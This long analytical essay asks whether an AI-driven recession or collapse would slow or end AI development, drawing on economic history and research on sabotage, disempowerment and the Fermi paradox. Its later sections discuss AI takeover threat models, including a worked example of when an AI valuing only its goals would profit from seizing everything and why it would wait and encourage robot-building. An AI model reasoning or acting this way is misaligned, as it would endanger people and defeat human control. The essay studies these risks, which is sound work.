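A crash could come because AI earns too little, whereas the collapse scenario starts with AI doing people's work so well that firms replace them. Firms that replace staff with AI pay AI companies, which can use the revenue to build more data centres. If AI falls short of expectations, AI companies lose that revenue, but most office workers keep their jobs. It is therefore a mistake to add the losses from a failed boom to the unemployment from successful automation and treat the total as one likely crisis.

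AI could work well and still ruin its investors. Croucher points to the American telecom companies that spent heavily on networks in the late 1990s. Many went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and other firms used the networks. The same could happen to AI companies if competition pushed their prices down to little more than running costs, or if loans came due before enough customers arrived. Both problems could get worse if displaced workers spent less.

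Capable AI could also disrupt finance directly. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that a cyberattack on a bank, payment system or cloud provider could spread through the financial system. In more than 70 per cent of reported cases this year, attackers exploited software flaws when the supplier had had almost no time to fix them, more than double the share in 2021. Vamvakidis and Wu expect advanced AI to speed up both attack and defence. Such a crisis could cut off investment even while AI was selling very well.

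### Limits on building and using AI

Voters can block data centres that investors are willing to fund. Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. In the American midterm elections that November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres favoured restrictions, according to NDTV Profit. AI shares then fell sharply (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Electricity bills are one reason for the backlash. Croucher cites research that found data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses.

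A pause on approvals leaves existing data centres running. If a state has ten in operation, four under construction and six awaiting approval, a year's pause delays the six, and their owners may build them in another state. Moving becomes harder if many places refuse at once, because a site also needs a large power connection and those are already scarce.

Other rules limit the use of AI but not its development. A tax on automated jobs, like the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, would make firms keep more of their staff. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bans fully automated port equipment. If rules like these became common, AI companies would sell less and have less money for training, but their researchers could continue working.

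Governments could also limit the development of new models. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed. AI and chip shares fell around the world, according to Investing News Network, but chip shares recovered within about a week. Restrictions would cause a stall only if they lasted for years and covered nearly every country with the chips, electricity and researchers to continue development.

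A political crisis in a chip-making country could be more damaging than any of these laws. South Korea had one in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours and impeached him less than two weeks later. The country's memory-chip factories kept working, and SK Hynix reported a record profit for that quarter. But the crisis was very short, and the courts and parliament still functioned, so it is weak evidence of how the factories would fare in a civil war or an invasion.

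### Sabotage between states

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it feared the project would succeed. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it first. They describe methods ranging from espionage and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres.

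If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a rush for AI dominance, none should attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself. They want states to make clear to one another how they would escalate, and to keep large AI data centres away from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people.

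For this to work, each state must know roughly how far its rivals have got and be able to set them back. Both could be difficult, because a project might advance through better software, which is harder to observe than a construction site, and might spread its work over many places. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might also attack too early and start a war.

Successful deterrence would slow AI without damaging anything. If deterrence failed, an attack would probably delay training more than it affected finished models, since the owner can keep copies elsewhere. Only repeated attacks, or a war that cut off the supply of chips, would be likely to cause a stall.

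### Why a downturn could speed automation up

A company loses fewer sales by reorganising an office during a recession, because its staff have less to do, and falling profits give managers a reason to try. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found support for this in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. They studied routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly-line work, in which people follow well-defined steps. They found that 88 per cent of American job losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s had come during recessions or within a year of them. Output recovered afterwards, but most of those jobs did not return.

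In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found that after the recession of 2007–2009, employers in the hardest-hit American cities raised their education and experience requirements more than employers elsewhere did. The requirements remained higher in 2015. Firms that raised them also tended to invest more in computers, which suggests that they had changed how they worked and were not simply taking advantage of a large pool of applicants.

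The pattern may be limited to the United States. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017). They found that in recent recoveries, industries with more routine work did not restore employment more slowly than other industries. Computers and industrial robots were available in all these countries, so technology alone cannot explain the American pattern. Differences in employment law or in how firms respond to temporary falls in sales might matter as much.

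AI could fit the American pattern better than earlier machines did. A factory that wants a robot has to pay for it upfront, often with a loan, and banks lend less in a recession. An office can rent AI by the month and cancel if it doesn't work. After a crash in AI investment, computing power from bankrupt companies' data centres might also be cheap to rent. On the other hand, a firm with few customers already has spare staff, and wages rise slowly or fall when many people want work, so managers might see no need to automate.

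A recession could therefore slow the training of new models while existing models spread to more firms. The extra sales would give AI companies some money for training, but probably less than investors had been providing.

Governments are the other possible source of money. After the chip shortage of 2021, the United States set aside about $52 billion for its semiconductor industry in the CHIPS Act of 2022, partly because it feared depending on Taiwan for chips. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the struggling chip maker Intel. A government that saw AI as essential to its security could do the same for a failing AI company.

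That $52 billion, spread over several years, is only about 7 per cent of what the four big cloud companies are spending in 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu also say governments have much less room to support their economies than in the past, because debt and borrowing costs are high. Governments are therefore unlikely to rescue the whole industry. Paying for one or two frontier projects would be much cheaper, since a government would not have to build data centres for millions of private customers. Even one such project would prevent a complete stall.

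### Three earlier crises

The Great Depression, the dot-com crash and the Soviet collapse differed greatly in depth. The figures below are approximate and come mainly from official statistics.

| | Fall in output | Return to earlier output | Fall in electricity generation | Return to earlier generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression, United States | 26% from 1929 to 1933 | 1936 | 14% from 1929 to 1932 | 1935 |
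| Dot-com crash, United States | Under 1% in 2001 | Within a year | Under 2% in 2001 | 2002 |
| Soviet collapse, Russia | 40% from 1990 to 1998 | About 2007 | 24% from 1990 to 1998 | Mid-2010s |

About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, but the power stations kept running, and their output fell mainly because factories used less electricity. American industry also kept developing new technology. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that the 1930s brought more technical progress than any comparable period in American history. Manufacturers' research laboratories employed about 11,000 scientists and engineers in 1933 and about 28,000 in 1940. DuPont first made nylon in 1935, and the Douglas DC-3 airliner first flew that year.

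The government also helped extend the grid. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity. In 1935 President Roosevelt, whom the economic crisis had brought to power, set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build power lines. By 1940 about three in ten farms had electricity.

The Depression did much more political damage in Germany, where it helped the Nazis to power. The war that followed destroyed factories and power stations across Europe and Asia, but it also led governments to pay for radar, jet engines, nuclear weapons and early computers. Frontier technology kept advancing through both the slump and the war, partly because the American mainland escaped the fighting. A war over Taiwan could be different, since it would endanger the most advanced chip factories.

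The dot-com crash is the closest precedent for a failed AI boom. The Nasdaq fell 78 per cent from its peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002, and did not pass that peak until 2015. The wider economy barely shrank. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and returned to their earlier level in 2004. Chipmakers kept moving to smaller and faster circuits throughout those three years, because a company that stopped would have lost its customers when demand returned.

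AI companies now have larger debts and commitments, which could make a crash worse for the economy than the one in 2001. Chips also lose their value much faster than fibre-optic cable. Cable that a bankrupt company laid in 2000 could still carry traffic in 2010, but AI processors left idle for ten years would be old and inefficient. AI would therefore have to find paying users sooner than the internet did to benefit from equipment that bankrupt companies leave behind.

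### Did technology stall in Russia?

Russia after 1990 is the best evidence that advanced technology can decline for a long time while basic services survive. Most Russian homes still had light and heating, although life was much harder and often shorter. The number of researchers roughly halved between 1992 and 1998. Airliner production fell to a handful of aircraft a year. The Soviet space shuttle, Buran, flew once, in 1988, and Russia cancelled it in 1993. The much older Soyuz spacecraft kept flying. Companies might similarly keep running finished AI models after they could no longer afford to train new ones.

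The Russian grid also shows that electricity supply can continue when customers cannot pay for it. By 1998 the national electricity company was receiving only about a fifth of its payments in cash. Customers settled other bills with goods or promises, or did not pay at all. The power stations stayed open partly because the gas company Gazprom kept supplying fuel without full payment. If the gas had come from a foreign company that insisted on cash, the outcome might have been much worse.

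Armenia, another part of the Soviet Union, had that kind of failure. It closed its nuclear power station after an earthquake in 1988, and then a war with Azerbaijan cut off most of its fuel. In the winters of the early 1990s, many families had electricity for only an hour or two a day. The country restarted one of the reactors in 1995, with Russian help. The collapse of Soviet institutions made the crisis worse, but the blackouts were caused by the loss of nuclear power and the wartime loss of fuel.

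In *Disorganization* (1997), the economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer found that after central planning ended, output fell furthest for the goods with the most complex production. Their explanation is that Soviet factories often had only one supplier for an important part. When the plan no longer forced suppliers to deliver, any one of them could hold up production by finding a better buyer or demanding too much money. If each supplier has a 95 per cent chance of delivering, a bakery that depends on three suppliers gets everything it needs 86 per cent of the time, but an aircraft factory that depends on 20 does so only 36 per cent of the time.

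An AI chip is far more complex than a Soviet airliner, and its makers also rely on sole suppliers such as ASML. Private companies do have protections that Soviet factories lacked, including long-term contracts, stocks of parts and the prospect of large profits if they keep delivering. But those protections depend on courts and banks, which a collapse could shut down.

Russia's experience could either overstate or understate how far technology would decline in a worldwide collapse. Its chip industry was already years behind the West's and often copied Western designs. After 1991, Russian buyers could import better chips, so the domestic industry lost its customers as well as its state funding. In a global collapse there would be no better chips to import, and old chip factories might have more customers than ever. Foreign competition therefore made Russia's technological decline steeper than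 it might be in a global crisis of the same size.

But outsiders also softened the Soviet collapse. Russia could buy foreign computers and spare parts, borrow from the IMF, and sell oil for dollars. Its scientists could continue their work in Germany or the United States. If the main chip-making countries failed together, nobody could supply those things. Recovery could then take longer than Russia's 17 years. The most advanced chips kept improving through the 1990s because Intel and TSMC hardly needed the Soviet Union. A collapse confined to Taiwan could harm AI far more than the Soviet collapse did, even though it would involve far fewer people.

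### Telling a slower AI from a faster one

The big American cloud companies are due to give their spending plans for the year in late January 2027, which should provide the first useful sign of the November sell-off's effects. If they planned to spend much less than the projected $935 billion, construction would be slowing. Training might not slow until a year or more later, because data centres ordered before the sell-off would still be opening. A slowdown in training the most advanced models would show up in the amount of computing power used for the largest new ones.

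Rental prices for AI chips are a more ambiguous measure. They could fall because customers had lost interest, or because bankrupt owners were selling capacity cheaply to a growing number of users. The share of chips in use would help to distinguish these cases. Low prices would suggest that the crisis was slowing AI's spread if many chips were idle, but speeding it up if most were in use.

To judge whether a recession had hastened the automation of jobs, economists would have to wait for sales to recover. Suppose insurers laid off a third of their claims staff in a recession and two years later were handling as many claims as before. If they had spent the saved wages on AI and hired nobody back, the recession would probably have hastened automation. Comparing them with insurers in countries that had avoided the recession would give stronger evidence, because those insurers might have cut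 just as many jobs over the same period.

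## Would an AI-caused collapse end the danger from AI?

A recession might slow AI for a few years, but a collapse could stop it for decades, because AI needs people to run its power stations. That dependence might not prevent an AI from ruining the society it relies on, and a collapse that stopped AI could still leave people no better off.

### Would an AI protect the people it needs?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. If an AI killed everyone while power stations and chip factories still needed people to run them, it would also destroy itself, because it would lose its electricity and could never replace its chips.

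One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that the AI might work out how to run everything alone. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, but argues that the AI could not be confident of succeeding without trying. An AI that had never run a chip factory would be risking its whole future on skills it had never used.

Another objection is that the AI could practise first. AI Impacts replies that people would easily notice an AI making its own chips or maintaining its own power grid, but companies want to automate this work anyway. If a chip maker spent five years removing people from its factories to save money, its AI would get the practice with the company's encouragement.

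The AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to keep the supply chain going until it could replace them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because so many people in so many countries would have to cooperate. If the AI succeeded, it would still have to keep those workers alive, along with the farmers and doctors they rely on. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt sudden extinction than to doubt that AI could rule over people.

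Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals would have less reason to seize power. It acknowledges that some danger remains, since some people kill others and then themselves.

One reader objected that the essay never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long.

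The length of that time matters because the deterrent wears off, as it does in Mohseni's model. At first, the AI's uncertainty about whether it would survive alone strengthens the deterrent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 60 units a year of whatever it values while it shares the world with people, and would get 100 if it took everything and survived. If it has a 30 per cent chance of surviving alone, taking everything is worth only 30 units a year on average, so it does better by sharing. Once robots raise that chance to 90 per cent, taking everything is worth 90, more than it gets by sharing. An AI that cared only about its own goals would therefore have good reason to wait, and to encourage people to build robots.

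None of this helps if the disruption is unplanned, because no AI is weighing the risk of collapse. A program that screens job applications, for example, cannot predict a collapse or act to avoid one.

Even far-sighted AI systems could fall into the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe for layoffs, if each controlled only a small part of the economy. Suppose 1,000 of them each run a company and can save it $1 million a year by paying less towards grid repairs, but each cut does $5 million of damage, shared equally among all the companies. Every system makes the cut because its own company bears only $5,000 of the damage that cut causes, but together the cuts leave every company $4 million worse off. People also have a strong reason to protect the farms and power stations they depend on, yet they have fought wars that destroyed them.

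### Could AI rebuild from what was left?

Some critics doubt that losing human workers would stop a very capable AI for long. They imagine a world where everyone has died and one AI remains, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two simple robots. The robots collect chips and solar panels from nearby houses, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. The AI would take a long time to learn to make new chips, but in the meantime it could use the hundreds of millions already in homes and data centres, and solar panels can last 30 years.

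A collapse would probably cut off power to an AI in an ordinary data centre, but an AI with its own solar panels might keep running. Without people, the grid would probably go down within days, and an AI with no electricity cannot rebuild anything, which is the usual argument that a collapse would end the danger. Many home solar systems also switch off when the grid fails, but a good electrician could get round this with car batteries and common parts, and so could a robot with the same skills.

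The amount of power is a bigger problem. Because of nights and clouds, a 400-watt solar panel produces only about 60 watts on average. A 300-watt home graphics card would need five panels and some batteries. A server with eight modern AI processors can use 10 kilowatts, which would take about 170 panels. If the AI needed 1,000 such servers, it would need about 170,000 panels, as many as a large solar farm has, and two clumsy robots could not look after them. The thought experiment therefore depends on how much computing power a brilliant AI would need, which nobody knows.

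The AI would also have to make new chips before the old ones wore out. Half would fail within about 23 years at the failure rate of the Titan supercomputer's processors, or within just over two years at the much higher rate in the *GATE* model. Careful cooling and lighter use could make the chips last longer.

Critics expect that an AI could use a much simpler supply chain than ours, which companies designed to make chips cheaply. One option is electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a beam of electrons. The machines are far easier to build than ASML's lithography machines but very slow. If an ASML machine prints 150 wafers an hour and an electron-beam machine takes ten hours to print one, matching it would take 1,500 electron-beam machines. No company would pay for that many, but an AI with plenty of robots might build them.

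But printing is only one part of making a chip. The AI would still need pure silicon and special gases, and would have to carry out hundreds of other steps. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his family's garage, using second-hand equipment and materials he had bought. This shows that people can make simple chips without a giant factory, but an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and chips like Zeloof's are far too simple to run modern AI.

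Today's AI could not carry out any of this plan, because it cannot yet run robots well enough to maintain a power supply, let alone a chip factory. Rebuilding from remnants would become plausible only late in the period when AI still depends on people.

Human survivors could harm the AI or help it. They would want solar panels for water pumps and refrigerators, and might take the AI's. But if the AI ran in a guarded data centre with spare electricity, it could offer power to a nearby village in return for repairs, and so might not need robots.

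### Would a stall be only a delay?

After a collapse, people could restart AI even if it could not restart itself. The files for a large model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Some companies publish their models, and people around the world have downloaded copies, so a collapse would be very unlikely to destroy them all.

The files would not last forever, though. Many hard drives fail within ten years, but magnetic tape can last about 30. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on film in an old mine in Arctic Svalbard, and it expects the film to last 1,000 years. An archive like that could hold about 20 large models, but people would need a scanner to read the film and a powerful computer to run the models.

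Lost manufacturing skills could take longer to recover. The United States stopped making a material for nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank, in 1989. When engineers tried to make it again in the 2000s, they needed years to succeed. They eventually discovered that the original had worked because of an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised. Those engineers had a working economy, a large budget and some of the old records, all of which survivors trying to restart an advanced chip factory might lack.

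People rebuilding AI after a collapse would have a great advantage over those who first developed it, because they would know that it works. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network in 1958, more than 60 years before ChatGPT. Researchers spent many of the years in between on ideas that led nowhere or had to wait for faster computers. Anyone who still had the published research could skip most of the failed ideas, but would still need fast computers.

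A collapse would rid the world of AI permanently only if people never again had enough working computers to run it. They would probably also have to live without much of modern medicine, transport and communication. If people recovered, they would eventually be able to build AI again and would face the same danger. They might be more careful the second time, or they might be poorer, more divided and more willing to take risks.

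### When people depend on an AI that stops

Stopping AI could itself cause a disaster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner describe such a disaster, in which a fully automated economy loses the AI that runs it. They suggest that the AI might stop because it has found a way to give itself unlimited rewards without doing any work, or because it expects the future to be so bad, by its own standards, that it switches itself off.

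Their economic model explains why output would fall even if every factory were undamaged. Production needs both hardware, which does the physical work, and "software", which directs it and includes human thought as well as computer programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has enough hardware to produce 1,000 units, and that AI provides the thinking for 990 of them and people for ten. If AI stops, output falls to ten units and the rest of the hardware stands idle.

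If people had produced ten units before AI arrived, they would be back where they started. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario they could be much worse off, because the AI has replaced the machines that people knew how to use. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this would permanently ruin humanity's future depends on the state of the world when the AI stops. A town that had kept its old pumping station in working order might have water again within a day, but one that had demolished it would have to build another without the AI that designed its replacement.

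Ordinary software has already caused a mild version of this disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to restart many of the machines in person, but most organisations recovered within days. They still had people who understood the computers, and pilots and doctors who could do their jobs once the computers were working again.

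Hospitals could prepare for an AI failure by holding drills without AI a few times a year. Companies could do the same, but each would lose money during its drills while its competitors kept working. The more reliable AI became, the harder it would be to justify paying people to maintain skills they almost never used.

### Severe damage and lost capacity to recover

One disaster can kill more people than another yet do less damage to humanity's long-term future. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that two catastrophes with similar losses could have very different results if only one left people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. Recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable human future and does not have to restore today's institutions or technology.

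One way to calculate the risk of a permanent disaster is to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it leads to at least one of three outcomes: extinction, a permanent loss of the capacity to sustain civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance of then avoiding all three outcomes. The risk is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. Raising the chance of avoiding them to 90 per cent would halve the risk, as would halving the chance of a catastrophe. Stores of seeds, spare transformers and printed repair manuals could therefore reduce the risk as much as measures to prevent a collapse.

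It would be very hard to prove that a collapse was permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a particular date does not prove it. For example, a region that had been without electricity for 50 years might get it back in the 51st.

There are good reasons to expect people to rebuild eventually. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from the loss of most of its population. Britain had fewer than ten million people when James Watt improved the steam engine in the 1760s. Survivors today would start with improved crops, vast amounts of refined metal in abandoned buildings and cars, and libraries, so they would not have to rediscover how electricity works.

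MacAskill worries most that people will already have burned the most accessible coal, which a new industrial revolution might need. Wood, rivers and salvaged solar panels could replace some of it, but no society has industrialised that way. Continued fighting could also prevent a recovery, because people are unlikely to build a dam if they expect an army to capture it.

All of this applies to a collapse in which AI has stopped running. If one army or company still had working AI systems, it could have a large advantage over everyone else. Survivors might then recover their farms and factories but never regain control over how their society was run.

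### When machines stay supplied and people do not

The strongest counterexample to the idea that an AI-caused collapse would stop AI too is an economy that keeps supplying AI after it has stopped serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could happen without a war, a takeover or a sudden crash. It argues that past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they ran on human labour. An army, for example, cannot fight for long if its soldiers starve. If machines did the work, a system could keep running without meeting people's needs.

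Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a storm damages two power lines and the electricity company can afford to repair only one this month. One line serves 50,000 homes that pay $60 million a year. The other serves a data centre that pays $300 million, so the company repairs that line first. If it makes the same choice after every storm and gradually stops maintaining the other line, the homes will eventually have no reliable power, although nobody decided to cut them off.

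The paper suggests that entertainment, or drugs that keep people in a pleasant mood, might remain cheap and plentiful while necessities became too expensive. Economic growth would increase the supply of manufactured goods much more than that of scarce natural resources. If manufacturing output grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, they would still have five times as many manufactured goods as before. But the amount of farmland would not grow, so the same fall in their share would leave them with only a twentieth of the land they farm now.

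Services could fail for most people before AI was self-sufficient. If AI needed 30 million workers, and each worker needed another four people for support and family, companies would have to keep only 150 million people well supplied. The other eight billion could lose services without interrupting AI. The number of workers AI needs is therefore a poor guide to how many people its dependence on them protects.

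Countries that live on oil are a partial comparison. In Equatorial Guinea, a small workforce produces oil that has brought the government enormous revenue since the 1990s, yet much of the population has remained poor and without reliable clean water. Norway also became rich from oil, but it shares the benefits widely. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and they gave citizens a say in how the government used the money. An economy that needs few workers can therefore still serve everyone, but the people who control it have less reason to share the benefits voluntarily.

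People would still have some power at first, because they own land and shares, vote, and serve in the police and armed forces. A government could require companies to restore electricity to homes before data centres. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on investments or public payments but gradually lose their influence over the economy. They acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that does not rely on human participation, so it is hard to say how likely the worst outcome is.

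### Has AI destroyed other civilisations?

For about 60 years, astronomers have searched for signs of technological civilisations around other stars and found none. One possible explanation is a "Great Filter", a step so difficult or dangerous that almost no civilisation gets past it. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is that step. He suggests that civilisations develop superintelligence before they can settle other planets, and that most therefore last only 100 to 200 years after they become able to communicate by radio.

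He estimates the number of communicating civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances that they have suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by how long a civilisation can communicate. With optimistic values for life and intelligence, the number at any time is about 0.01 times that period in years. If civilisations can communicate for 100 to 200 years, there would be one or two at a time, which would be very hard to find.

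Space may be silent because life and intelligence are rare, whether or not AI is dangerous. Garrett notes that biologists suggest probabilities for both that are many orders of magnitude lower than the ones he assumes. If the combined probability were 1,000 times lower, civilisations would have to last 100,000 years on average for the galaxy to contain even one.

Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Rival powers might put AI in charge of weapons and unintentionally start a nuclear war, which would destroy both the people and the machines. Or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers. But Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would depend on its makers for survival, and he says machines would be especially well suited to exploring space. If such machines outlived their makers, astronomers might expect to see signs of them.

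*Beware Future Filters* made this objection in 2010, arguing that a powerful hostile AI cannot be the filter if it would leave a visible mark on the universe. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) builds on that point. So Garrett's proposal can explain the silence only if the machines also fail or survive without leaving a trace we could detect.

The forum post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes that most hostile AI systems would be unstable, for example because their goals might contradict each other or change whenever the AI examines them. The post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* discusses a proposal by the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio that AI might have no urge to expand, but argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably also want to spread.

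In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) offers a different explanation, in which the machines last for a very long time. He argues that advanced civilisations soon switch to technology we cannot detect, in which case the silence is not evidence that AI destroys anyone. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between the time we could first detect it and the time we no longer could. This takes about 500 years if technology doubles in power every 25 years, but only about 20 if it doubles every year.

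*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also argues that the machines may already be in space. It is hard to explain why a civilisation whose industry runs itself would not send out at least some quiet probes, perhaps to preserve its knowledge or to observe other living worlds. These could be too small for us to notice.

The collapse scenario fits Garrett's first proposal better than a takeover does, because AI that ruined its makers while it still needed them would fail too. But to explain why we see no other civilisations, collapse would have to happen to nearly all of them, and none could recover. A collapse that only delayed AI would not be enough, because a civilisation that rebuilds can try again. If it had a 10 per cent chance of getting through safely on each attempt, it would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Even if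 every recovery took 10,000 years, 20 attempts would take only 200,000 years, which is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

### Three cases compared

| | Does AI stop? | Does the harm stop? | Do people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slump | No, but training may slow | Only when people have enough income again | Very probably, within years |
| A long failure of power and trade | Mostly, except at a few guarded sites | Most direct harm from AI stops, but the collapse keeps doing harm | Probably, if they keep enough skills and can live in peace |
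| An economy that drops human needs | No | No | Only if they regain control of resources |

Suppose a slump leaves one worker in eight without a job for three years. Investors cancel some new data centres, but the existing ones keep running, and firms may use the slump to automate more jobs. The AI that replaced workers is still there, so the slump could last longer than an ordinary recession if employers have no reason to hire again. Even so, the country still has electricity, hospitals, and a government that can tax and spend, including on higher benefits for the unemployed.

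In the second case, power and trade fail across most of the world for ten years. Most AI stops within days, and automated fraud, surveillance and layoffs stop with it. People still die because insulin factories have closed and city water pumps have no power. Most of the deaths would probably come early, before people had found other ways to get food and clean water. Places with a hydroelectric dam and nearby farms might recover first. Once they could trade for computers, they could load an old model from a drive and use AI again. Armies or other powerful groups might get it first.

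If people lost the skills and peace they needed to rebuild, they might never develop AI again. That would end the danger from AI, but only because the collapse had done permanent damage.

An economy could stop meeting human needs without any blackout or crash that everyone would recognise as a crisis. Data centres would expand, and official figures could show rapid growth, while power cuts in poor neighbourhoods grew longer and public clinics closed. A government that acted early could tax the data centres and pay for the clinics. If it waited until machines did nearly all the work and AI companies supplied nearly all its revenue, the companies could threaten to move elsewhere, and the people facing power cuts would have little to bargain with.
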